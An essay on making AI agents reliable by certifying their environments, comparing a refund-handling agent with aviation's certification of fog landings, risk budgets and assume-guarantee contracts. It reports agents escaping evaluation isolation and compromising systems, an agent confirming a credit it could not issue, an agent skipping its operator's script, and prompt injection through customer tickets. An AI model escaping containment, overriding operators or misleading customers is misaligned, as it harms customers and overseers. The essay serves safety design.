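# Making AI agents reliable by certifying their environments

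## What does it mean to certify an agent's environment?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts through software or machines to reach a goal, with limited human direction. Its environment is everything outside the agent that it senses or acts on, including tools, data, websites, permissions and other agents. A responsible body certifies the environment by formally stating that it meets a published requirement under stated conditions. The more familiar way to make an agent safe is to improve the agent itself, and researchers disagree about how much each approach can contribute to safety.

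In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare the choice between changing agents and changing their environment to road safety. Driver training changes the driver, while traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras change the road. They call measures that change the environment agent infrastructure, meaning systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. Roads need both kinds of measure, and agents probably do too. The dispute is over which kind a company may rely on when the other fails.

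The word "agent" has no settled meaning. A single OECD report lists around ten definitions, according to *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an article for the French data-protection regulator's research lab. For most purposes it is enough to follow Chan and colleagues, who count the AI model and the parts that make it run, such as its memory, as the agent. Everything the agent reaches through a tool is outside the agent.

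### An agent that issues refunds

Suppose a company sells software subscriptions and gives its refund requests to an agent. DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent, described such a job in early 2026. The agent opens the support platform in a browser and reads the customer's ticket. It logs in to the account system to find the subscription, takes the dates and plan from the billing system, and checks them against the refund policy. Then it starts the cancellation, calculates the refund and drafts a reply. The agent uses a browser because internal tools often have no API. The company can choose to require a person's approval before the agent issues any refund.

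An interface is a way into a system, and here it is a set of web pages designed for staff. The agent has to work out which buttons exist from either a screenshot or the page's code. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) points out that both are poor sources, because screenshots omit the contents of collapsed menus and page code includes a lot of detail irrelevant to the task.

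A permission is something the system lets a particular caller do. An agent with a staff login has a staff member's permissions, so if staff can refund $5,000 from the billing page, the agent can too, even if its instructions forbid it. This matters because customers write the tickets the agent reads, and a complaint can contain a prompt injection, which is text placed in an agent's inputs that makes it follow someone else's instructions.

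The same agent could use a refund API, an interface through which one program sends requests to another. An API is machine-readable, meaning that it states the available actions, inputs and results in a form software can parse, but this alone doesn't restrict what the agent can do. The payments company Stripe issues its customers a secret key to their account, and any person or program holding that key can create charges, issue refunds, read customer data and trigger payouts, according to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*. Lù and colleagues warn that an agent with a powerful enough key can skip the password prompts a person would see on the web page.

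A permissioned API accepts only the actions that a given caller is authorized to take. At Stripe, a restricted key defines the fixed list of actions. The account owner sets each resource to "none", "read" or "write", and the default is "none". The spending limit is set separately. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, an administrator can block refunds above a chosen amount or hold them until a reviewer approves, and a request that nobody approves lapses after 14 days. Stripe's *API keys* describes a tag for keys used by autonomous agents, for example to process refunds. Refunds from a tagged key need a reviewer's approval by default, but an administrator can loosen or delete that rule, so two companies with the same API may have given their agents very different environments.

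### What agents do unattended

By late 2026, AI agents that handle refunds are ordinary products. *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Amazon Web Services added new capabilities to its customer-service agents at the start of December. DeepL's agent can pass tickets to sub-agents that work in parallel. Other agents write software or work for hours on research and office tasks with nobody watching.

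When a person checks each step an agent takes, they can correct mistakes as they happen. Without that check, mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, with independent errors, finishes a 50-step job without a mistake about 60% of the time (0.99 to the power of 50). This figure is only an illustration, because real errors cluster and agents catch some of their own. An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo if it makes payments than if it only writes sentences in a chat.

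Much larger failures have already happened. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over an alleged attack by 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026). According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, the agents were taking part in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards in the model. They used shared infrastructure to get past their isolation, and they compromised systems at both companies. It is hard to draw a simple lesson from this, because the agents had less restraint than usual and the environment also failed to contain them.

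### Testing, conformance, authorisation and certification

People use "certified" to mean at least four different things. The clearest guide is *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by a specified method. Running the refund agent through 1,000 invented tickets and counting the correct outcomes is a test, and the result is a number. Carnahan and Phelps stress that a test does not include an attestation, the formal statement that a thing has met its requirements.

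Conformance means that a thing meets the requirements of a technical standard. Its value depends on what the standard covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose cord meets an electrical safety standard, which gives no assurance about the heating element. Similarly, a refund API could fully comply with a data-format standard and still accept a refund of any size. Suppliers may declare conformance themselves, but Carnahan and Phelps consider this suitable mainly where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties or recalls can deal with bad products.

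Authorisation is permission to act. NIST's glossary entry *authorization* includes two senses that are easy to confuse. One is the set of access privileges granted to a user, program or process, such as the restricted key. The other is a senior official's decision to let a system operate and to accept the risk. A support director who signs off the refund agent has authorised it in this second sense. The director may have good evidence, but the company is still making its own decision about its own risk.

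In certification, an independent body examines the evidence, decides whether the thing meets the requirement, and issues a statement. Many schemes add surveillance, which is repeated checking to keep the statement valid, or require recertification at fixed intervals. An expiry date is especially important for agents. Chan and colleagues observe that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates, and they leave open when a certifier should revoke a certificate. A certificate for the refund desk's environment might state that this version of the API refuses any refund above $500 from an agent's key and logs every attempt. It might be valid for twelve months or until somebody changes the approval rules.

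A certificate can be genuine without showing that an agent is reliable. DeepL advertises that its agent meets ISO 27001, a standard for how organisations manage information security, for which independent bodies issue certificates. A company could meet this standard while its agent paid the wrong customers. Certifiers can also be unreliable. Chan and colleagues recount that TRUSTe, which sold privacy certification to websites, often carried out none of the checks it claimed to make. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

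Official work on agents is at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a program, launched in February 2026, that will produce voluntary guidelines, support open protocols and fund research on agent identity and security. This work could give certifiers a standard to certify against, but the program does not issue certificates.

### Three positions

One position is that safety depends mainly on the agent's competence and values. Its best argument is that an agent can do harm without exceeding its permissions. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support-desk task in which a user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, although none of the agent's tools can issue one. An agent that confirms the credit anyway misleads the customer without exceeding any permission. In another task, two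 customer accounts look alike, and a refund to the wrong one could fall within every spending limit. No list of rules will anticipate all such cases. An agent with good judgement can use it anywhere, including on the many websites that nobody will ever certify.

An agent's judgement can work for or against its operator, though. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) prints the reply of an agent that had authority to refund $500 and correctly escalated a request for $899. The same agent also took its operator's customer-retention script for a prompt injection and skipped it, which a customer might consider decent but the operator might consider insubordinate. On the competence position, success means that the agent does what a conscientious and well-informed employee would do, even in new surroundings, and asks when it is unsure.

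A rival position relies mainly on the environment for safety. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. A reference monitor, which is software outside the model, checks every request against a policy before the request takes effect, and the agent cannot bypass it. The paper's main reason is that attackers kept defeating the defences researchers built into image classifiers, and have kept defeating those built into language models.

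*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) argues that the harm lies in over-privileged actions, which exercise authority the user did not grant. Whether an instruction to refund $899 is proper or a breach depends on what the user authorised, which the instruction doesn't state, so training a model to recognise dangerous text is the wrong approach. Li and Zhao report that a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out 78% of a set of disguised attacks. In one example, the untrained model refused to delete a user's account.

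I̶n one respect Li and Zhao go too far.

An operator can write the grant into the agent's instructions, and the agent with the $500 limit evidently knew about it. But instructions don't guarantee that the agent will follow them, and that weaker point still favours a check outside the model. In an example from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a customer asked for a $989.70 refund for a returned tablet to go to a Mastercard, although store policy allowed refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card already on file. The agent agreed, but a policy check outside the model stopped the payment.

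On the environment position, success means that no forbidden action takes effect, whichever model the company uses and whatever has gone wrong inside it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not count a forbidden action as a violation if the monitor blocks it in time. The paper acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people wanted, and it leaves hallucination and deception inside the model out of scope. In the tablet case, the check stopped the payment after the agent had already promised it. That can count as a success on the environment position, but the promise must count as a failure on the competence position.

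The remaining position is to approve the agent and its environment as a pair. Its supporters can argue that neither has a safety level of its own. A $500 refund limit may be safe for an agent that errs once in 10,000 refunds but dangerously high for one that follows instructions in any ticket it reads. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) moves in this direction. It defines an operational envelope for an agent, which includes the actions it may take, the subjects it may reason about, the safety properties that must hold in every run and the regulations that apply to it. A certificate then ties one version of the agent to the evidence from its tests.

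Joint certification goes further. A certifier approves an operation only when the agent, its environment and its operator each meet matching requirements. The operator here is the company, which must keep someone on duty to review large refunds. The operation as a whole succeeds if refunds of up to $500, made by this version of the agent through this API with reviewers on duty, meet a stated error target, and if the operation stops whenever any part no longer meets its requirements. A false promise to a customer counts as a failure only if the published requirement covers what the agent tells people. The obvious drawback is the number of approvals, but matching requirements reduce it because a certifier can assess each agent and each API against a common standard without examining every combination.

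Aviation has decades of experience certifying machines together with their surroundings. For a landing in fog, regulators approve the aircraft, the crew and the airport against matching requirements for a given class of visibility, and the landing may go ahead only when all three qualify. Aviation's record could help us learn how engineers divide a safety target between a machine and its surroundings, what the downsides are, and what crews do when ground equipment fails, but it could not establish that the same scheme would work for software agents. Agents may receive messages written to mislead them, which fog does not do to an autopilot. Landing is also one narrow task that crews repeat many times, and an aircraft type stays in service for decades, while a company may replace the model behind its refund agent several times a year.

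## How did aviation come to approve landings in fog?

Britain's Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, formed the Blind Landing Experimental Unit (BLEU) to work out how aircraft could land when the pilot could not see the runway. The unit started in 1945 and 1946 at two airfields in Suffolk, Woodbridge and Martlesham Heath, according to *The development of Automatic Landing*, a memoir by an engineer who joined it in 1955. British airlines badly needed a way to land in fog, which could close London's Heathrow Airport for days at a time in winter.

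Pilots already had radio beams to follow. Taylor (1945), in *Automatic Blind Landing*, reported that a skilful pilot could follow a beam down to 200 or 250 feet, about 1,200 yards short of touchdown, and then land if the ground was visible. Below that height the beams were too inaccurate, partly because buildings reflected them. BLEU planned to improve the guidance all the way down to the runway and have an autopilot follow it instead of the pilot.

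The unit recorded 100 automatic approaches at Woodbridge, and Taylor separated the aircraft's errors from the beam's. Taylor used the probable error, which is the distance that half of the results exceed. Measured from the runway's centre line, it was 16 yards. The beam contributed 11 yards, because it did not lie exactly along the centre line, and the control of the aircraft contributed 12. (Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so 11 and 12 make about 16.)

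With the bell-shaped spread that Taylor assumed, an aircraft that carried errors of this size to touchdown would miss a runway 60 yards wide about one time in five. A perfect autopilot on the same beam would still miss about one time in fifteen, so BLEU could not solve the problem by improving the aircraft alone.

### How an aircraft lands itself

Airports settled on the instrument landing system (ILS), a pair of radio beams from the ground that guide an aircraft to a runway. The localizer, a row of antennas beyond the far end of the runway, marks the centre line. It sends two tones, at 90 and 150 hertz, which are equally strong along that line. To an approaching pilot, the 90-hertz tone is stronger left of the line and the 150-hertz tone is stronger right of it, so comparing the tones shows which way to steer. A second antenna beside the runway uses the same method to mark the glide path,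 a descent of about 3 degrees.

An automatic landing then goes like this:

1. The autopilot turns the aircraft onto the localizer beam and lines it up with the runway.
2. The aircraft meets the glide path, and the autopilot follows both beams down while an automatic throttle holds the speed.
3. Near the ground the glide path becomes unreliable. A radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground, takes over the vertical guidance. In the sequence BLEU demonstrated, the autopilot left the glide path at 100 to 150 feet and held the aircraft's attitude steady down to about 50 feet, according to *Recent Progress in All-Weather Landing Techniques*.
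4. At about 50 feet the autopilot begins the flare. It raises the nose to slow the descent, and the throttle closes.
5. After touchdown comes the rollout, in which the autopilot uses the localizer beam to stay on the centre line until the aircraft has slowed down.

Taylor gave the rule for the flare. The autopilot controls the aircraft so that

H + k (dH/dt) = 0

where H is the height and k is a time in seconds. The rate of descent is then always H divided by k, so it shrinks as the aircraft gets lower. BLEU found that k worked best at about 4.5 seconds. At 50 feet this gives a descent of 11 feet per second, which is an ordinary approach speed, and at 9 feet it gives 2 feet per second, which Taylor considered safe for touchdown. Pilots landing by eye followed the same kind of curve with k at about 1.5 seconds, so they levelled off later and more sharply.

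A radio altimeter measures the height above whatever lies beneath the aircraft, and just before touchdown that is the land in front of the runway. Taylor considered uneven ground a major difficulty, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, still does. Its *Manual of All-Weather Operations* (2024) identifies a critical strip that extends 60 metres to each side of the centre line and at least 300 metres before the start of the runway. If the ground there rises or drops sharply, the autopilot may act too early or too late.

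The beams and the autopilot also need to be more accurate the lower the aircraft goes, because an error that a pilot could easily fix at 300 feet can be too large to fix at 100. On a 3-degree slope, an aircraft 300 feet up is about 5,700 feet from the point where the slope meets the runway (300 divided by the tangent of 3 degrees). At 100 feet it is about 1,900 feet away. Suppose a small sideways correction takes ten seconds. At 180 knots the aircraft covers about 3,000 feet in that time, so it can finish a correction started at 300 feet but not one started at 100. Most airliners approach more slowly, but even at 140 knots the aircraft covers about 2,400 feet in ten seconds, which is still more than the 1,900 feet available.

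### From test flights to Category III

BLEU therefore used different guidance near the ground. *Blind Landing*, which Charnley wrote while superintendent of the unit, describes the system. It used the ILS for the approach, then switched to a radio altimeter and to leader cables, which produced a magnetic field that the aircraft could follow along the runway. In December 1962 the Minister of Aviation told Parliament that the system had made more than 10,000 safe landings (Hansard, 1962). It was entering service in Royal Air Force bombers, and the minister was still discussing a civil version with the manufacturers of two airliners, the Trident and the VC10.

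The first automatic landing with paying passengers came on 10 June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident flew from Paris to Heathrow. Airways' *6/10/1965* describes it as the world's first automatic landing of an airliner in scheduled service, but only part of it was automatic. *Ear-to-ground* (1965), a note in an engineering journal that summer, calls it an "Autoflare" landing and reports 80 passengers on board. In an autoflare landing, the autopilot controls the aircraft's pitch through the flare, while a pilot keeps the wings level and steers by hand. The Air Registration Board, then the approval body for British aircraft, had approved this limited operation a week earlier.

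Engineers then automated the throttle. As localizers improved, they left the autopilot's steering engaged for longer and no longer needed the leader cables. The FAST Museum, an aviation museum in Farnborough, dates the first genuinely blind landing in scheduled service to 4 November 1966.

By then regulators were sorting low-visibility landings into categories, with stricter requirements as visibility got worse. The Trident qualified for Category II in February 1968. That December a French airliner, the Sud Aviation Caravelle, became the first aircraft to qualify for Category III, the most demanding. The Trident followed in 1972, more than two decades after BLEU began, even though the basic method had worked in tests from early on.

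In 1971, the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima*, which covered landings with as little as 700 feet of visibility along the runway. Its eleven pages and appendix listed what the airport, the aircraft, the pilots and the maintenance staff each needed.

The airport needed a Category IIIa ILS, approach lights, lights set into the runway, normally three instruments for measuring visibility, and a way to control traffic near the ILS antennas. The aircraft had to carry two ILS receivers, two radio altimeters, an automatic throttle, failure warnings and flight controls with a backup. Captains had to practise automatic landings and go-arounds (abandoning the landing and climbing away), and prove their skill again every year. The airline had to train its maintenance staff and keep its test equipment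 accurate.

The FAA first allowed an airline that met the list's requirements to make automatic landings in 1,000 feet of visibility. To qualify for 700 feet, the airline had to make 100 successful landings with each type of aircraft in normal service, over at least six months. Crews filled in a form for every attempt, including abandoned ones. The airline also had to document failures caused by air traffic control or a faulty ground signal. The trial therefore tested the aircraft together with the airports it used, and the FAA could see which had caused a problem.

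Six years later the FAA decided it had been too strict in some respects. Two terms help explain the change. A fail-operational landing system can complete the landing after one part of it fails. When a fail-passive system fails, the aircraft keeps flying steadily, but the pilot must land by hand or go around.

The FAA's *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* (1977) let certain aircraft with fail-operational systems make Category IIIa landings on runways whose ILS the FAA had previously limited to Category II. It also let airliners up to the size of a Boeing 727 use fail-passive systems if the pilot could see enough of the runway at 50 feet. When the FAA announced these changes, it cited "considerable experience and further review" but gave no figures, so it is hard to judge how much evidence it had. It had at least started with cautious rules and gathered that experience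 before relaxing them.

Runways got their own approval process. The FAA's *Procedures for the Approval of Facilities*, an order to its staff, sorted ground facilities into three types and listed the American and foreign facilities that qualified. The FAA's next revision of the landing rules, *Criteria for Approval of Category III Landing Weather Minima*, added Category IIIb for even worse visibility.

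### The categories today

Two measurements define the categories. Decision height is the height at which the crew must go around unless they can see enough to continue. Runway visual range is how far a pilot on the centre line can see the runway's markings or lights. The table compares ICAO's definitions with those in the FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018).

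| Category | Decision height (ICAO and FAA) | Runway visual range (ICAO) | Runway visual range (FAA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 200 ft (60 m) or higher | 550 m or more, or a general visibility of 800 m or more | 1,800 ft or more |
| II | Below 200 ft, but at least 100 ft (30 m) | 300 m or more | 1,000 ft or more |
| III | Below 100 ft, or none | Below 300 m, or no limit | Below 1,000 ft |

The two sets of figures are almost identical, since 1,800 feet is 549 metres and 1,000 feet is 305 metres. Well-equipped aircraft can get permission to go below the usual limits of a category.

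Older documents divide Category III into IIIa, IIIb and IIIc. The FAA dropped these labels in 2011, and ICAO removed them from its manual in 2024. The FAA now assesses the aircraft, the crew and the runway's approach separately, and the most restrictive of the three sets the limit. If a crew may land in 300 feet of visibility but the aircraft or the approach needs 600, the limit is 600 feet.

The FAA also explains why it chose particular figures. A pilot at a height of 50 feet needs a visual range of at least 600 feet to confirm that the aircraft will touch down in the right part of the runway. At the middle of the runway, 400 feet is enough to check that the rollout guidance is working and to take over if it fails. The lowest figure, 300 feet, is what a crew needs for slow rollout and taxiing, and in 2018 no American airline could land in less. ICAO likewise recommends a minimum of 75 metres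 for aircraft with good rollout guidance, because the crew must be able to see to taxi, which in practice takes better visibility than landing does.

### Who approves the aircraft and who approves the airport

ICAO describes its method as a "total-system concept", with ground and airborne elements. The country where the airport is, the State of the Aerodrome, is responsible for the facilities, services and obstacles on the ground. The airline's home country, the State of the Operator, is responsible for the aircraft, the crew and their procedures. It shares responsibility for the aircraft with the State of Registry, where the aircraft is registered, though the two are often the same country.

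For example, when a Japanese airline lands at Frankfurt in fog, Germany has certified the airport and oversees its ILS, lights and air traffic control. Japan has certified the airline and checked its aircraft and crews. The airline works out its own limits for Frankfurt by a method Japan has approved. Those limits can't be lower than any Germany has set, unless Germany specifically agrees. Neither country approves the individual landing, which goes ahead if the reported conditions are within the limits and everything it depends on is working.

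This division lets an airline use a foreign runway without either country inspecting both the airport and the airline, but each country must trust the other's work. In 1971 the FAA accepted a foreign airport if the local authority had approved it and its equipment was equivalent to the American standard. It accepted a foreign airline if the airline's regulator had authorized these landings and the airline certified that its program was equivalent. ICAO acknowledges that countries still differ in how they certify airports.

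Of the two countries, ICAO gives the State of the Operator primary responsibility for safe take-offs and landings. Airlines and their regulators therefore can't rely on the airport's certificate alone and must also consider whether a particular aircraft suits a particular runway. Where the ground before the runway is very uneven, an airline may need to assess each aircraft model there separately. Common standards make most of these individual checks unnecessary, but some aircraft still can't use some Category III runways.

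### Keeping the airport in its approved condition

An airport that qualifies for Category III landings isn't always ready for them. In good weather, vehicles move around freely and aircraft wait close to the runway. When fog arrives, the airport switches to low-visibility procedures, the rules for Category II and III approaches and low-visibility take-offs.

In some countries the switch to low-visibility procedures begins when the runway visual range falls below a set figure, typically 800 metres. Staff remove unnecessary vehicles, stop construction work if necessary, and lock or inspect unguarded gates. Below 550 metres, controllers normally use stop bars, which are rows of red lights across the taxiways that lead to the runway. ICAO expects crews on the ground to be able to see and avoid other traffic down to about 400 metres. In thicker fog they need more help, such as ground radar, because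 the tower controller may not be able to see the aircraft either.

Traffic on the ground can also disturb the ILS beams, because a large metal object near an antenna reflects the signal and can bend the path an autopilot follows. Airports therefore protect two areas around the localizer and glide path antennas. They keep all vehicles and aircraft out of the critical area whenever an approaching aircraft depends on the ILS. The sensitive area extends further, and the airport controls parking and movement there. Its size depends on the equipment and the category of landing, so each country works out the boundaries for its own airports.

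Even the aircraft using the runway can disturb the beam for the next one. A departing aircraft must fly past the localizer antenna before an arriving aircraft descends to 200 feet. Controllers may also leave a longer gap between landings, so that one aircraft is clear of the protected areas before the next depends on the beam. This can reduce how many aircraft a busy airport handles in fog. A newer landing system, which uses a ground station to correct satellite signals, does not need these restrictions.

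### When the crew must give up the landing

Under a rule called the approach ban, an aircraft may not descend below 1,000 feet above the airport unless the reported visibility meets the crew's limit. According to ICAO, the ban helps instrument approaches run regularly, reduces the number of approaches that are very unlikely to end in a landing, and spares crews from deciding whether to land at a low height where they are vulnerable. If the visibility worsens once the aircraft is below 1,000 feet, the rules may let the crew continue to decision height and look for the runway.

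At decision height the crew must see enough of the lights or markings to judge where the aircraft is and how it is moving. If they can't, they go around. In Category III a fail-passive landing system always needs a decision height, usually of at least 50 feet, because the pilot may have to take over.

Crews with a fail-operational system may have no decision height and instead use an alert height, which concerns equipment rather than visibility. If a duplicated part of the landing system or the ground equipment fails above the alert height, the crew must go around. Below it, the aircraft must be able to land safely after any single failure. The FAA allows airlines to set the alert height at 200 feet or lower, typically no lower than 50 feet. An aircraft descending at 12 feet per second reaches the runway from 200 feet in about 17 seconds, so the backup only has to work for a short time.

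The FAA requires that a safe go-around be possible from any point before touchdown, except after failures that the manufacturer has shown to be extremely improbable. An aircraft may lose its Category III capability after several failures together, but it must still be able to climb away safely. The wheels may touch the runway if the crew starts a go-around very low, so designers must show that systems that respond to touchdown, such as automatic brakes, will not make the climb unsafe. The airport must also keep a zone around the runway free of obstacles to protect aircraft that go around.

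### Which features do the safety work?

An autopilot following a bent radio beam may work exactly as designed and still fly the aircraft towards the edge of the runway. A more precise autopilot would only follow the wrong path more closely. To reduce this danger, the airport keeps lorries and other aircraft away from the antennas, where they could bend the beam.

In Category I the crew is a second safeguard, because at 200 feet they must see the lights and may notice that the aircraft is off to one side. In the thickest fog they may see very little before touchdown. The autopilot then does more of the flying, with less chance of anyone catching a mistake, so safety depends more on the ground signal, the protected areas and the duplicated equipment. I therefore think aviation's record supports controlling the environment when human checks are weak more than it supports controlling it everywhere.

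A certificate also can't show that the airport is in the right condition on a given night. Monitors check the ILS signal continuously, and instruments beside the runway measure visibility. ICAO wants controllers to tell crews promptly about any change in the beams, the lights or the weather reports. If a controller is unsure whether a fault matters, the general rule is to report it and let the crew decide.

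Crews can often continue an approach after a fault. If a failure affects only the equipment needed for Category III, the FAA lets a trained crew switch to the higher limits of Category I or II, as long as the remaining equipment supports them. The crew makes the switch at a safe height and goes around if they can't see the runway at the new decision height.

The go-around makes all the other requirements easier to meet. Because a crew can safely abandon the approach at almost any point, an early fault usually leads to a delay and extra fuel use, and the equipment has to keep working through a failure only during the last few seconds. A go-around works because the aircraft can climb, the airspace ahead is clear and there is somewhere else to land. A software agent may have no safe way to abandon its task unless someone builds one. The refund agent can safely abandon a case until it sends the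 money, but stopping it afterward does not bring the payment back.

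## How is a safety target divided between an agent and its environment?

Aviation engineers generally accept that no more than one landing in ten million should end in a fatal accident because of a failure in the ground equipment, the aircraft or the pilot. ICAO's *Annex 10 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* (2018), which sets the international standards for radio navigation equipment, applies this target whatever the visibility, but visibility determines how responsibility is divided between the pilot and the equipment. In Category I, where visibility is best, responsibility rests almost entirely with the pilot, while in Category III, where it is worst, the equipment must be good enough to meet the target.

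An engineer designing a localizer needs a narrower target than this, so ICAO gives guidance from outside the aircraft its own share of the risk. ICAO allows failures of that guidance to destroy an aircraft in at most three landings in a billion, which is 3% of the total risk. The other 97% covers all other causes.

### From one target to several

Integrity is the probability that ground guidance does not send an aircraft false information without warning, and continuity is the probability that the guidance does not stop while an aircraft depends on it.

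ICAO sets figures for each using a risk tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the faults that could cause it. It adds the probabilities of faults that could each cause the accident alone, and multiplies those of faults that must happen together. ICAO's worked example is a Category III landing with a microwave landing system, which has the same figures as the best class of ILS. One transmitter gives sideways guidance and another gives vertical guidance.

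1. Each transmitter may send false guidance in at most 0.5 landings in a billion, so the two together may do so in one.
2. ICAO assumes that the pilot cannot catch this in time. Every case counts as a lost aircraft, which makes one in a billion.
3. The sideways signal stops on average once in 4,000 hours, and the aircraft depends on it for 30 seconds. The chance of losing it in that time is about two in a million. The vertical signal stops once in 2,000 hours, but the aircraft needs it for only 15 seconds, so the chance is the same. Together they make four in a million.
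4. If a signal stops, the crew climbs away without it. From a study of past accidents, ICAO estimates that this ends in disaster one time in 4,000. Four in a million divided by 4,000 is one in a billion.

The total is two in a billion, which leaves a margin of one in a billion. The signal is allowed to stop 4,000 times as often as it is allowed to mislead, because crews nearly always survive losing guidance when they know it is gone.

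ILS equipment has four service levels. Level 1 is for equipment that has not been shown to meet Level 2. The figures for Levels 2 to 4 apply separately to the localizer and the glide path.

| Level | False guidance, per landing | Loss of signal | Average time between losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10 million | 4 in a million per 15 seconds | 1,000 hours |
| 3 | 0.5 in a billion | 2 in a million per 15 seconds | 2,000 hours |
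| 4 | 0.5 in a billion | 2 in a million per 30 seconds (localizer) or 15 seconds (glide path) | 4,000 hours (localizer) or 2,000 hours (glide path) |

An older edition of the ICAO guidance, *Information and Material for Guidance in the Application of the Standards*, recommends Level 2 for Category I and requires Level 3 for Category II and the old Category IIIa. Level 4 is for the full range of Category III, including the rollout. National regulators turn such guidance into rules. The Philippine aviation authority, for example, requires at least Level 3 for Categories II and III (CAAP, 2023).

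Engineers can also move risk from one part of the tree to another. ICAO gives the example of an approach among obstacles, where the crew cannot safely climb away without guidance and needs a backup source. If the aircraft is exposed to the obstacles for 60 seconds, the design uses the whole allowance of three in a billion. If the exposure rises to 90 seconds, the airport could keep the risk within the limit by improving the main guidance from one loss in 4,000 hours to one in 6,000. Improving the backup from one loss in 1,000 hours to one in 2,250 would also be enough.

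### How the ground equipment meets its figures

No transmitter is reliable enough by itself. A monitor removes the signal if it goes outside its limits, so false guidance reaches an aircraft only if the transmitter goes wrong and the monitor misses it. For certain types of ILS, ICAO gives the probability as

P = T² / (α₁ α₂ M₁ M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the average hours between failures of the transmitter and of the monitor. One in α₁ transmitter failures produces a false signal, and one in α₂ monitor failures leaves the monitor unable to detect it. T is the number of hours between checks of the monitor. (This version applies when checks of the transmitter are no more frequent than that.)

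Suppose, with invented figures, that the transmitter and the monitor each fail once in 10,000 hours and that one failure in ten is dangerous. With a check every two hours, P is 0.4 in a billion, which meets Level 4. With the same equipment and a check once a day, P is 58 in a billion, more than 100 times the limit. A hidden fault lasts until a check finds it, so the certified environment includes the maintenance schedule as well as the transmitter. The equipment can test its own monitor automatically without interrupting the service, so frequent checks need not be a burden.

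For Levels 3 and 4, ICAO suggests two continuously running transmitters, one connected to the antenna and one on standby. Several monitors vote on whether the signal is correct. Batteries or generators keep everything running for at least two minutes after a power cut, so that an aircraft close to the runway can finish its landing. If the monitors reject one transmitter, the other continues without a spare, and the system automatically reports its lower level of continuity. Under the older guidance, the ILS lost its Category III status at that point.

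Airports can measure continuity directly. Before an ILS gets Level 4, it typically runs for at least 6,400 hours, or about nine months, although ICAO accepts a confidence level as low as 60%. Airports cannot measure integrity this way because dangerous monitor failures are so rare that the trial would take far too long, so ICAO relies on a rigorous analysis of the design. The figure of 0.5 in a billion is therefore a calculation, and the risk tree assumes that the equipment has no design errors.

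### What the aircraft must do

The aircraft's maker must show that the aircraft can land using the airport's signal. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems used for Takeoff, Precision Approach, Landing* (AC 20-191) sets out one acceptable way to show this for Categories II and III. It covers the performance, integrity and availability of the equipment on board. Makers can combine flight tests with simulated landings, for which the FAA supplies models of headwinds, crosswinds and turbulence. For satellite-based guidance, it also supplies a model of the signal that includes sudden jumps and malfunctions. The approved limitations go into the flight manual. The document is not legally binding, so a maker may propose another method.

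EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, uses the airport's standard as an input to the aircraft's approval. EASA's *Signal-in-space models for approach and landing simulation and fault analysis* takes most of its ILS values from Annex 10, so a manufacturer who uses the models tests the autopilot on beams with the errors that a compliant airport may have.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Computer scientists call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning and use it to check large systems one part at a time. Each part has a contract that states what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if the assumption holds. The aircraft's contract guarantees a safe landing if the beams stay within the published limits, and the airport's contract guarantees that they will. Together the two contracts imply a safe landing.

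The same reasoning could apply to the refund agent, whose certifier might assume that the API refuses any refund above $500 and that the billing records are up to date. If the API's certificate covers the refund limit but not the records, the agent could pay the wrong amount even though both the agent and the API met their contracts. Much of the work in joint certification would be finding such gaps.

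Contracts can also depend on each other. The API's certificate may assume that the agent holds only one key, while the agent's certificate assumes that the API enforces its limits. The argument can still work, even though it looks circular, if it proceeds one step at a time. If both parts start in a correct state, and each keeps its guarantee at the next step as long as the other has kept its own so far, then neither can be the first to fail.

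### A bound on harm

Basic assume-guarantee reasoning deals with guarantees that always hold. Real environments sometimes depart from their certified condition, so a safety target needs probabilities. Let E mean that the environment is in its certified condition throughout a job, and let H mean that the job causes harm. Then

P(H) ≤ P(H given E) + P(not E)

Every harmful job happens either inside or outside the certified condition, so the probability of harm is at most the probability that a job is inside the condition and harmful, plus the probability that it is outside. This bound holds even if the agent and the environment tend to fail together, because it adds their probabilities of failure instead of multiplying them.

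It is often too pessimistic, though, because it counts every departure as harmful. If a monitor detects the departure, the agent can stop. Let D mean a detected departure and U an undetected one. Then

P(H) ≤ P(H given E) + P(D) × P(H given D) + P(U)

P(H given D) is the chance that the stop itself goes wrong. In the landing example, a lost signal is a detected departure, and this chance is one in 4,000. False guidance is an undetected departure, so its full probability counts toward the risk.

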